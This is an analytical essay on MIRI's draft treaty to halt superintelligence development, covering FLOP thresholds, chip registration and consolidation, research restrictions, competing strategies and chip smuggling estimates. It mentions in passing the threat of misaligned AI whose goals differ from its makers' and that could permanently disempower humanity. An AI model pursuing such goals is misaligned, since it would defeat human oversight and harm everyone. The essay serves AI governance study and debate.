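# David Abecassis and the MIRI agreement on limiting AI training and consolidating AI chips

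## The agreement and the case for controlling chips

David Abecassis is a researcher on the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI's staff believe that building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, with anything like today's methods would probably cause a catastrophe. In November 2025 the team published a draft international agreement to prevent that, written by Abecassis, Aaron Scher, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta as equal contributors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) makes a short argument for a halt. Its appendices contain a full treaty text with commentary, a staged path towards it and a study of how to find existing chips.

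The report has since appeared in two other forms. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 condenses the fifteen articles for general readers. In July 2026 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the paper under the same title in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They kept the original abstract, in which they call the plan "technically sufficient to forestall the development of ASI if implemented today". The abstract was eight months old by then, and the argument depends a good deal on how long the plan would remain sufficient.

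The four authors do not ask readers to share MIRI's pessimism. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be far more than governments accept from nuclear power or any other industry. In a 2023 survey at leading AI conferences, 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or higher, assuming AI comes to outperform people at everything. The authors worry about misalignment, in which an AI's goals differ from those its makers intended. An automated process, not a programmer, determines how a modern AI behaves, and nobody can yet predict with confidence what it will do in situations unlike its training.

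That process is called training. A model consists of a very large number of numerical values, called parameters, and training sets them by repeatedly running data through the model and correcting it. Post-training adjusts the parameters afterwards. Inference means running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. All of this is arithmetic, and a training run is usually measured by its total number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP). The agreement measures hardware against the H100, a widely used AI chip from NVIDIA that performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Computing equipment of any make with the same capacity counts as one H100-equivalent.

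Large-scale training takes many chips. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and about thirty models had passed that mark by 2025, according to the estimate MIRI gives. A single H100 running at full speed would take about 320 years to complete a training run of that size. Finishing it in three months would take about 1,300 chips at full speed, and in practice two or three times as many, because chips rarely reach their rated speed.

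Under the agreement, states may not allow training runs above 10^24 FLOP or post-training above 10^23, and any run above 10^22 needs approval and monitoring. They must also bring every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility, track new chips, let inspectors check what the chips are used for, and restrict research that would undermine these limits. The Executive Council, initially the United States and China, sets policy and approves short-notice inspections by unanimous decision, so each member has a veto. The Coalition Technical Body handles daily tracking and verification. In an emergency, its Director-General can change a key threshold for up to thirty days without the Council's approval. A state may withdraw on twelve months' notice. Signatories may take what the draft calls Protective Actions, from trade restrictions up to military force, against anyone who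 tries to build ASI.

People could keep using existing models, and developers could keep building narrow systems such as self-driving cars or medical diagnosis tools. The halt might last decades. Scher and colleagues would lift it only after alignment research had years of demonstrated success. They acknowledge that the halt would mean lost benefits, the end of the American lead, expense for industry, a risk of leaked secrets and some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also acknowledge that no government is ready to sign, so they propose starting with small steps, such as domestic tracking of AI hardware and advance notice of major training runs, and building up to verified limits.

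### Why chips

A rule that forbade only dangerous models would require someone to know before training which models will turn out to be dangerous. The field has no reliable way to predict when a system will acquire a dangerous ability, as Scher and colleagues point out, and nobody knows what scale of training would produce one. Testing the finished model comes too late for their purposes. Once a model exists that can do catastrophic harm merely by running, governments have to police inference as well as training, which takes far more intrusive controls. A model able to do much of AI research would be worse still, because it could find more efficient algorithms and so make up for the chips that the agreement withholds. Governments also can't count on being warned in time to stop. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its wider research agenda notes that a calamity might come without any "warning shot".

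So the agreement has to limit something that goes into making a model. AI has improved through more computation and better algorithms. Algorithms are ideas and code, which people can copy easily, and MIRI concedes that software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. Chips are much easier to monitor. Each costs tens of thousands of dollars, frontier training needs thousands of them, and only a few companies can make them. A building full of them uses enough electricity to be noticed. Inspectors can find the chips, count them and check whether they are training a new model or running an old one, so companies can keep running existing AI services while frontier training stops.

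Controlling chips also suits two governments that distrust each other, because chips are physical objects that can be inspected. The draft commits the United States and China to sending inspectors and using their own intelligence services, so neither has to believe what the other reports about its models or intentions.

Chips are therefore the easiest ingredient of AI to monitor, but Scher and colleagues argue that capping computation would fail by itself. Better algorithms would let developers reach the same capability with less computation, until a dangerous training run could fit on ordinary consumer machines. The draft therefore restricts research too, a measure Scher and colleagues call "normally a bad idea". Verifying those restrictions relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work among the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the relevant skills. These methods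 give weaker evidence than counting hardware, so the agreement's limits on research are less well protected than its limits on computation.

The plan also depends on AI continuing to require large amounts of computation. A method other than deep learning, the technique behind current models, might need far less. Even within deep learning, OpenAI's o-series models improved by using more computation at inference, which a cap on training does not limit. The four authors see this as an early sign that the conditions the plan relies on may be changing. They think an agreement would probably suffice if made soon but might not if made late.

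### Making superintelligence impossible to build

In his own MIRI essay, *The Coalition*, published on 24 November 2025, Abecassis addresses why rival powers would accept such limits. He thinks wartime alliances between enemies who face something worse are a better comparison for plans like this one than the usual one, nuclear nonproliferation. His examples are Athens and Sparta against Persia, Churchill and Stalin against Hitler, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists against Japan. In his view, states that saw ASI as a threat on that scale could set aside their other quarrels.

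Alliances such as NATO exist to deter an attack, whereas a wartime coalition exists to defeat an enemy. Abecassis imagines a plausible near future in which either the United States or China is fairly sure that ASI would kill everyone, and the other has enough doubt to hesitate. In this scenario, some governments and companies elsewhere still oppose any halt, and a few of them believe ASI would bring them unlimited wealth and power. Threats would not deter actors who expect to win everything, so he concludes that the coalition has to make it impossible for anyone to create ASI by unsafe methods. He adds in a footnote that it may be enough for the worried states to fear that such actors exist.

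Nonproliferation also falls short, because it stops a dangerous technology from spreading but lets the great powers keep and improve it. The agreement binds the great powers too, and aims to keep anyone from developing the know-how. Abecassis accepts AI policy researcher Helen Toner's argument that dangerous AI is very hard to contain while frontier capabilities keep advancing, but he denies that they must keep advancing. If research stops along with large training runs, a violator has to hide years of preparatory work as well as the final run.

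The historical cases are better support for Abecassis's claim that bitter rivals can combine quickly than for the idea that they would stay together. By the dates he gives, the longest-lived of his seven coalitions, the Chinese one, lasted ten years, and several lasted two. All of them faced an enemy that was already fighting. He grants that ASI is not an external threat in that sense and that its danger is not yet clear to everyone, though he expects it to become clearer. Even then, a halt may have to last decades, long after the first alarm has faded, and either member could leave with a year's notice.

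### Rival strategies

A global halt is one of several options under discussion. In 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised a list of seven strategies open to the United States, including dominance, joint development with China, deterrence and a moratorium.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the best-known case for deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), each great power watches the others' AI projects and stands ready to sabotage any bid for dominance, by cyberattack if possible and by striking the data centre if necessary. States don't have to sign a treaty or trust their rivals. They also don't have to accept MIRI's view of misalignment, because a rival's superintelligence endangers them even if it obeys its makers perfectly. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi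 Mowshowitz explains that such a system might yield superweapons or undermine nuclear deterrence. The threat of sabotage is credible because data centres are large and hard to move.

Abecassis answers that some actors cannot be deterred, and that the nonproliferation measures Hendrycks and his co-authors add are aimed at terrorists and rogue states, leaving the superpowers free to continue. MAIM has another weakness, which follows from the argument about prediction. A threat of sabotage works best when both sides can recognise the forbidden step before someone takes it. If nobody can tell in advance which training run will be the dangerous one, a rival has to guess when to strike. With a fixed limit on computation, both sides at least know which training runs are forbidden.

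The agreement still allows sabotage. Article XII, on Protective Actions, lets signatories act on credible evidence that a state or other actor is trying to build ASI. They can restrict trade and assets, ban visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. Cyber or military action is lawful only in an emergency or once other means are exhausted. As MIRI describes the terms, the attacker must limit collateral harm, explain its reasons publicly and stop when the forbidden work stops. The Executive Council then reviews whether the action was necessary and proportionate. These rules could restrain a strike on a smaller state, but they would do less between the two founders, China and the United States, because the Council acts by unanimity and could hardly rule against either of them. If one founder cheated, the other would be back in something close to MAIM, though with better information about what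 its rival was doing.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to slow AI development by regulating the laboratories. In September 2026 he called for a slowdown, and that November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. It would also let the government block risky training. One country can pass such laws alone, and they would cover the few firms that matter most. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not reach powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that developers can make it safe.

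Scher and colleagues had estimated a year earlier that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Lifland (2026) builds on the same point in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He argues that making the risk very small takes many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, so a deal with China is probably unavoidable. He would pause first, to signal seriousness, and then negotiate either the MIRI agreement, which he calls Plan S, or his own group's Plan A. Lawfare describes Plan A as the two powers opening their AI research to each other to an extraordinary degree. He would resume development, as slowly as possible, only if Beijing seemed set on racing regardless.

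The disagreement with Amodei is mainly about how long alignment will take, not about chips. If it takes only a year or two of careful work, domestic rules might be enough. Companies hope to shorten the work by having AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues doubt this plan because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while systems strong enough to solve it are dangerous to build before it is solved. They allow that the plan might work if developers were far more cautious than today's.

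Others would build defences and adapt, as societies have done with most dangerous technologies. This would keep the benefits of AI, need no worldwide inspection, and help against the misuse of existing models, which a cap on new training leaves in place. Scher and colleagues call the aim noble but insufficient. Some technologies favour the attacker, perhaps including biological weapons. Even where defenders would eventually win, as they may in computer security, attackers could have an advantage until vulnerable systems are secured. Scher and colleagues think it "overwhelmingly likely" that ASI would produce at least one weapon too dangerous and too difficult to defend against, but they give no estimate to support this. Their argument about misalignment is stronger, because adaptation depends on learning from failures, and no one could learn from a failure in which AI permanently disempowered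 humanity. They grant that humanity could probably survive the other dangers, from cyberattacks to mass unemployment. Defending against those dangers is compatible with a halt, and MIRI includes stronger critical infrastructure among the things to build during one.

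## How much training to allow, and whether FLOP is the right measure

Article IV of the draft applies three limits on training: the Monitored Threshold at 10^22 FLOP, the Strict Post-training Threshold at 10^23, and the Strict Threshold at 10^24.

A developer who wants to train a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must first give the Coalition Technical Body all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The agency's staff read the data under supervision, and inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the building. American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the facility, and both must approve in writing before training starts. Either can ask for changes. They check that the code uses only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, the agency's list of approved techniques. During the run, the agency can ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the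 partly trained model, and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

A Chinese inspector could therefore block a medium-sized American training run, and vice versa. The rule would affect far more than the big companies, because sixteen H100s, roughly what a well-funded university lab owns, can perform 10^22 operations in about a week.

The agency can exempt narrow systems and other work that its Director-General considers safe, such as safety evaluations. Exempt runs may exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision, unless a member of the Executive Council vetoes the exemption. The agency can change the thresholds, subject to the same veto. In an emergency, the Director-General can change the thresholds, the size limit for unmonitored chip clusters and the boundaries of restricted research for thirty days. Only a unanimous Council can keep such a change in force after that, so either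 founder could end an emergency cut by withholding its vote.

Chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision, and less precise operations are faster. The draft counts either the actual number of operations or their equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so a developer gains nothing by changing the precision. The count includes every process that adjusts a model's parameters, such as fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), but not prompting or ordinary use.

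Older models stay legal because a ban on them would be unenforceable. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had published the parameters of many of them for anyone to copy. Scher and colleagues accept that people will go on using these models, and use the 10^23 FLOP limit only to prevent large modifications. The limit may still allow some useful modifications. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so fine-tuning a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would typically stay under the limit. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey by the research group Epoch AI, lists a 2023 estimate that a single post-training technique can improve a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training computation would. Inspectors would at least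 see any such run above 10^22 FLOP.

### A line below the frontier

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model close to the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, took about 5 × 10^24. The agreement would make it illegal to train either model. The largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so the Strict Threshold is at most a hundredth of the frontier. A training run at the threshold costs around a million dollars.

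The team explains its choice of thresholds in MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. It would like to allow the most advanced AI that doesn't add much to the risk of catastrophe, but it writes that "nobody knows" how much computation would be too much. Companies have scaling laws, formulas fitted to past training runs, which predict how a model's error in predicting text falls as computation grows. But a lower error doesn't correspond to any particular ability, and the formulas hold only while algorithms and data quality stay the same.

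MIRI describes its FLOP thresholds as gambles. It is betting that nobody could train ASI with 10^24 FLOP using the methods available when the agreement starts, or with 10^22 FLOP using methods discovered illegally afterwards. MIRI doesn't think the frontier models of 2025 were dangerous in the relevant sense, but it suspects they were close to some dangerous abilities, such as helping novices make biological weapons. It also expected one to two years to pass before any agreement took effect, by which time a 10^24 FLOP training run would produce a more capable model. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake.

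This is a good argument for leaving a margin, but it doesn't single out 10^24. The same reasoning would support 10^25 with a smaller margin or 10^23 with a larger one, and the team says it isn't tied to its figures. A low limit is also harder to enforce, because inspectors are much more likely to notice 100,000 chips on a 10^26 run than 1,000 chips on a 10^24 run. There is precedent, though, for setting a limit below existing levels, since the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required its signatories to scrap dozens of capital ships.

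Existing laws set higher thresholds than the agreement does. The EU's AI Act applies extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which it treats as posing "systemic risk", and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26, including fine-tuning. One reader of MIRI's post warned that a limit so far below both would meet resistance for that reason alone. The reader thought legislators had chosen their figures for political feasibility rather than from safety analysis. The team replied that it had tried to provide that analysis.

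The laws also differ from the agreement in that crossing their thresholds brings reporting duties and closer scrutiny, not a ban, as Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) explains. Regulators want to single out the few most advanced models, so they face pressure to raise the thresholds as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10^26. France and Germany pushed for a higher EU threshold to spare their own firms, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). The European Commission put a review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). It still had not committed to a change in April 2026, four months before the rules became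 enforceable, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). A ban aimed at dangerous capability would instead have to lower its threshold over time, because better methods get more capability out of each operation.

### The case against FLOP

Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research lab, thinks FLOP is the wrong thing to measure. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changing fast. Small models now often beat much bigger ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. Cleaner data, better techniques and more computation at inference can all make up for a smaller training run. Some harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private data, appear in models far below any legal threshold.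 Hooker found no justification for thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP in the policies that use them, and thinks their loose definitions of FLOP make evasion easier.

Her comparisons of small and large models are weaker evidence than they look because they compare parameters, not FLOP. Training a small model can take a great deal of computation if the developer uses enough data. Her general point still holds, and MIRI cites her essay when it concedes that FLOP only roughly tracks capability. MIRI still uses FLOP because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can check the total by monitoring chips.

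Hooker's alternatives lack those advantages. She proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, combined with an index of several performance measures. The percentile would rise with the frontier, and nobody can measure a model's performance before it is trained. Her proposal would suit a law for deciding which finished models need attention.

Hooker and MIRI agree that nobody can predict which abilities will emerge at which scale. Hooker concludes that any particular threshold is arbitrary, while MIRI concludes that the threshold should be low. Her argument is stronger against a threshold meant to separate risky models from safe ones than against a ceiling with a wide margin. However, only someone who already takes the catastrophic risk seriously would think the margin worth its drawbacks. MIRI also relies more on FLOP than most defenders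 of compute thresholds do. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, support such thresholds but call them one tool among many and insufficient alone.

Hooker's point about inference is harder to answer. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests that dangerous amounts of inference might need clusters large enough to be monitored anyway. If smaller clusters are enough, inspectors would have to examine inference too. On algorithms and data, MIRI argues that FLOP would track capability more closely once the agreement had stopped both from improving, so its defence of FLOP depends on the limits on research.

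### How fast the cap loses its grip

Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that rate holds for five years, a legal training run of 10^24 FLOP will achieve what takes 3^5, or 243, times as much computation today. That is about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is frontier scale.

Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined scores from many tests with training computation and release dates. Its central estimate was sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold, and about ninefold among models with the best algorithms. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fitted a line through models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a capability level with less training computation than any earlier model.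 The result was 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the levels were averaged. Its forecast for the following year was about twentyfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The table shows, at four of these rates, how large a run with today's algorithms would have to be to match a future 10^24 FLOP run.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | After two years | After five years |
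|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 4 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^25 |
| Threefold | 9 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| Tenfold | 10^26 | 10^29 |
| Twentyfold | 4 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^30 |

The fastest estimates in the table measure catching up, not future progress. They show how quickly models trained with less computation reach a level that some model has already reached. A developer can catch up through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for 3% of the computation. Distillation can't take a model beyond its teacher's level, so during a halt it could bring legally trained models up to the level of the best existing ones but no further. How reassuring that is depends on how capable the best models are when the halt begins.

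Progress might also slow once training runs stop growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the efficiency gain it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, which underlies today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, from 6.3-fold in runs of 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Much of what looks like progress from new ideas may therefore come from using a few old ones at larger scale, which a cap would stop. But the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from them to 10^23. Epoch AI thinks better data also explains a good part of the progress, since models kept improving over the last year it examined though training computation grew little.

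Direct comparisons at a fixed budget give a slower rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training computation as GPT-3, released five years earlier, but does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Epoch AI infers a twofold to fivefold improvement each year. Even the threefold rate has already reduced the agreement's margin, because the authors chose 10^24 FLOP with the algorithms of mid-2025 in mind. At that rate, a run of that size in December 2026 should match a run of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP with mid-2025 algorithms, the scale of DeepSeek-R1. At a tenfold rate, it would match about 2 × 10^25. MIRI left the thresholds unchanged when it summarised the agreement in May 2026.

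### Restricting research

The limit on unmonitored clusters would have to shrink at the same pace. If it fell threefold each year, it would drop from 16 H100-equivalents to less than one within three years, and to the level of ordinary home computers within about five. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try. Progress can also jump suddenly. Ho estimates that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. Another such jump could come with little warning.

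Article VIII restricts research on methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and on methods for training it across scattered sites. The Coalition Technical Body would monitor some of this research and prohibit the rest, and nobody could fund, teach or publish what it prohibited. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal if it didn't advance general capabilities. The Whitelist would help enforce these rules, because an unfamiliar technique in the code of a monitored run would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

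The article also covers the design of better AI chips and better ways to make them. With more efficient chips, a training run needs the same number of FLOP but can fit in a smaller building that uses less electricity and is easier to hide. New manufacturing methods could produce chips outside the few factories that inspectors can watch.

American law has a precedent for research that is secret from the start. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is restricted even if a private citizen produces it. Courts haven't settled whether that is constitutional, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against a publication that planned to reveal how a hydrogen bomb works.

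Catching violators would be harder than writing the law. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop, or about 10^21 FLOP. Experiments of that size fall below both the 16-chip limit and the Monitored Threshold, and Scher knows of no method that would reliably find every such cluster. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so violators would also need to run larger tests, which are easier to detect. Scher lists 28 ways to detect or discourage forbidden research, including paid whistleblowing, resident auditors and sting operations, and warns that some are not ready for use.

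The agreement could work even if it didn't catch everyone, as long as it slowed research a great deal. Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, then even at 10% the 243-fold improvement would take fifty years instead of five. That would be enough for a halt lasting decades, if people, not AI systems, were still doing most of the research. Without limits on research, Barnett thinks a halt could last only a few months. He also rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, so the longer governments wait, the lower they will have to set the thresholds.

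## Finding, registering and consolidating existing chips

Inspectors can't enforce a limit on training unless they know where the chips are. According to Epoch AI, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined capacity of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and the equivalent of around 16 million was probably running. Article V requires each state to find the chips on its territory and bring all but the smallest groups into declared facilities.

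The draft defines a covered chip cluster as a set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (15,824 trillion 16-bit operations per second) or more memory than 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes). Chips form one cluster if they are in the same place, they work together over a network, or the links between the machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres. Scher and colleagues added the memory limit to make it harder to spread a forbidden training run across several small sites.

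Their examples include NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 server, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a group of 32 of Google's TPU v6e chips, and every supercomputer. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building also qualify, but two fall just outside the rule because they hold exactly 16 chips. AI chips can't be sharply separated from other advanced chips, so the draft covers any hardware that someone could set up to train or run AI, in large enough quantities.

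### What Article V requires

States have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to locate, inventory and consolidate their covered clusters. By the same deadline, each state must submit a register with the location, type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where it has them, and the equipment that links them, and it must update the register at least every 90 days. A state that plans to move chips, even within its own borders, must give 14 days' notice and wait for the Coalition Technical Body to approve, and inspectors may watch the move. In an emergency, the state can move them first and report as soon as practicable. A broken chip counts as working until that body certifies its destruction, because someone might otherwise repair it and use it in secret.

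Consolidation wouldn't change who owns the chips. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could mostly stay where they are, once inspectors had added monitoring equipment and physical security. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to send their chips to a larger facility and use them remotely, as customers of cloud companies already do. Governments could offer to buy the chips or subsidise the owners' electricity. In the United States, the government could also take chips by eminent domain, its power to seize private property for public use with compensation.

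Gathering the chips makes it easier for other states to disable them if their host breaks the agreement, which Scher and colleagues count as an advantage. It also gives a government a reason to hold some chips back, since its main rival could use the register to see exactly where to strike. But the United States and the Soviet Union accepted similar exposure in 1991, when they agreed under the START I treaty to exchange the coordinates of their declared strategic weapons.

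Sets of 16 H100-equivalents or fewer can stay where they are, as long as nobody combines them, rotates them between sites to avoid monitoring, or uses them for prohibited training. States must make "reasonable efforts" to notice when buyers assemble new clusters. The draft doesn't require anyone to register single chips, because its authors expect few loose chips to remain once the clusters are registered.

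### What sixteen chips can do

The limit of 16 comes from working out how long an undeclared cluster would take to reach the training thresholds. An H100 performs about 1,978 trillion 8-bit operations per second, twice its 16-bit speed. Scher and colleagues assume that a training run uses half of that, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips then perform about 1.58 × 10^16 useful operations per second, and reach the Monitored Threshold after

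10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.

Sixteen chips would need two years to reach the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. MIRI points out that a two-year training run would be unprecedented and that someone might notice it. But on the same assumptions, 16 chips would reach the 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training in about 73 days. Somebody could therefore download an existing model and modify it more than the agreement allows, on hardware that nobody has to declare. The agreement would forbid this, but chip monitoring would not reveal it. Better algorithms would also let the same 16 chips achieve more each year.

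### Finding the clusters

The timetable in Appendix D of the report starts with the largest clusters, which reach the thresholds fastest and are easiest to find. Scher and colleagues also rate eleven ways of finding chips, both for a state searching its own territory and for foreigners checking that it has done so. The table lists the methods they rate as very useful for each cluster size.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Found by | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Very useful for a state's own search | Very useful for checking another state |
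|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | Mandatory reporting, sales records, inspections, satellites, interviews | Mandatory reporting, sales records, inspections, satellites, power use, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | Mandatory reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews | Mandatory reporting, sales records, inspections, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
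| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days | Mandatory reporting, inspections, interviews, compensation, sting operations, black-market monitoring | Mandatory reporting, sales records, inspections, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years | Mandatory reporting, compensation, sting operations, black-market monitoring | Mandatory reporting, sales records, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |

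Satellites and power readings are useful because they don't depend on the inspected state's honesty, but they work well only for big sites. One H100 draws 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw 7 megawatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips alone, so the whole site would draw about 14 megawatts. A site like that needs its own substation and gives off a lot of heat. Sixteen chips would need about 22 kilowatts, which wouldn't stand out in an ordinary commercial building. To find small clusters, foreign inspectors have to rely on records and people who are willing to talk.

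Any cluster large enough to find easily could also pass the Strict Threshold quickly. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but a cluster of that size would pass the threshold in little more than a day. They are unsure whether clusters of 1,000, which would need less than two weeks, could be found, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. MIRI concedes in its post on thresholds that a limit of 16 "probably isn't reliably monitorable". The low limit still helps, because it gives the police grounds to act when they find a cluster and would deter universities and companies with reputations to lose. It would do much less to deter a government that wanted to hide a cluster.

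The appendix's timetable also conflicts with the treaty text. Article V gives states 120 days to locate and consolidate every covered cluster, while the appendix allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents. A state that took the full two years would be in breach of Article V for about twenty months. The authors may mean that owners must report their clusters within 120 days and that authorities then have longer to find unreported ones, but Article V doesn't make that distinction. As an alternative, they suggest staging the deadlines by cluster size, which would match what inspectors can do but give states more time to hide chips.

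One reader of the proposal thought the limit should be about 64 H100s. The reader took the largest existing training run to be 5 × 10^26 FLOP and calculated that 16 H100s, at half their 16-bit speed, would need almost 2,000 years to match it. Because existing models haven't caused a catastrophe, the reader would accept any cluster that needed about fifty years to match that run. The reader also allowed for algorithms ten times as efficient as today's, and so arrived at 64 chips. The team replied that the agreement aims to prevent all runs above 10^24 FLOP, not just frontier runs, and that 8-bit arithmetic doubles the speed. On the team's assumptions, 64 H100s would pass the Strict Threshold in six months and the post-training limit in 18 days.

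The two sides' underlying disagreement is about the Strict Threshold, because anyone who accepts 10^24 FLOP will end up with a limit fairly close to 16. A limit of 64 would spare more university laboratories but wouldn't be much easier to enforce, since Scher and colleagues expect detection to be hard in that range too.

### Where the chips are

Most of the world's AI chips should be easy to find. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72% of the capacity added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. This concentration fits the authors' expectation that inspectors would secure most chips within days, even though most clusters would take much longer. The authors based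 that expectation on a curve fitted to the data in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), in which a few very large clusters hold most of the chips.

The other 29% still comes to nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, spread among smaller cloud companies, AI developers, Chinese firms and many other buyers. (Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed and the draft by their 16-bit speed, so these totals only approximate what inspectors would count.) The chips' locations are also harder to establish than their owners. Epoch AI's public map of large data centres covers a minority of the world's capacity. Outsiders can sometimes estimate the size of a big site in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that one in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the largest American data centre. Intelligence services presumably know more, but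 neither government has published a count that the other could check.

The job is also growing. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is a tenth of the computing power the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025.

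### Smuggled chips

American export controls have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have evaded them. Smuggled chips are the least likely to appear in any register. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s had probably reached China through smuggling. They gave no source for the estimate, but later research mostly supports it.

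CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' descriptions of their stock implied that about 100,000 H100s were on offer in December 2024, though CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has the most detailed estimate of how many chips have been smuggled into China, and it combines two methods. The first adds up the cases in indictments and press investigations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gives a central figure of 530,000. The second multiplies the likely number of dealers in China by the likely sales of each, which gives 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's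 AI computing capacity and 3% of the world's.

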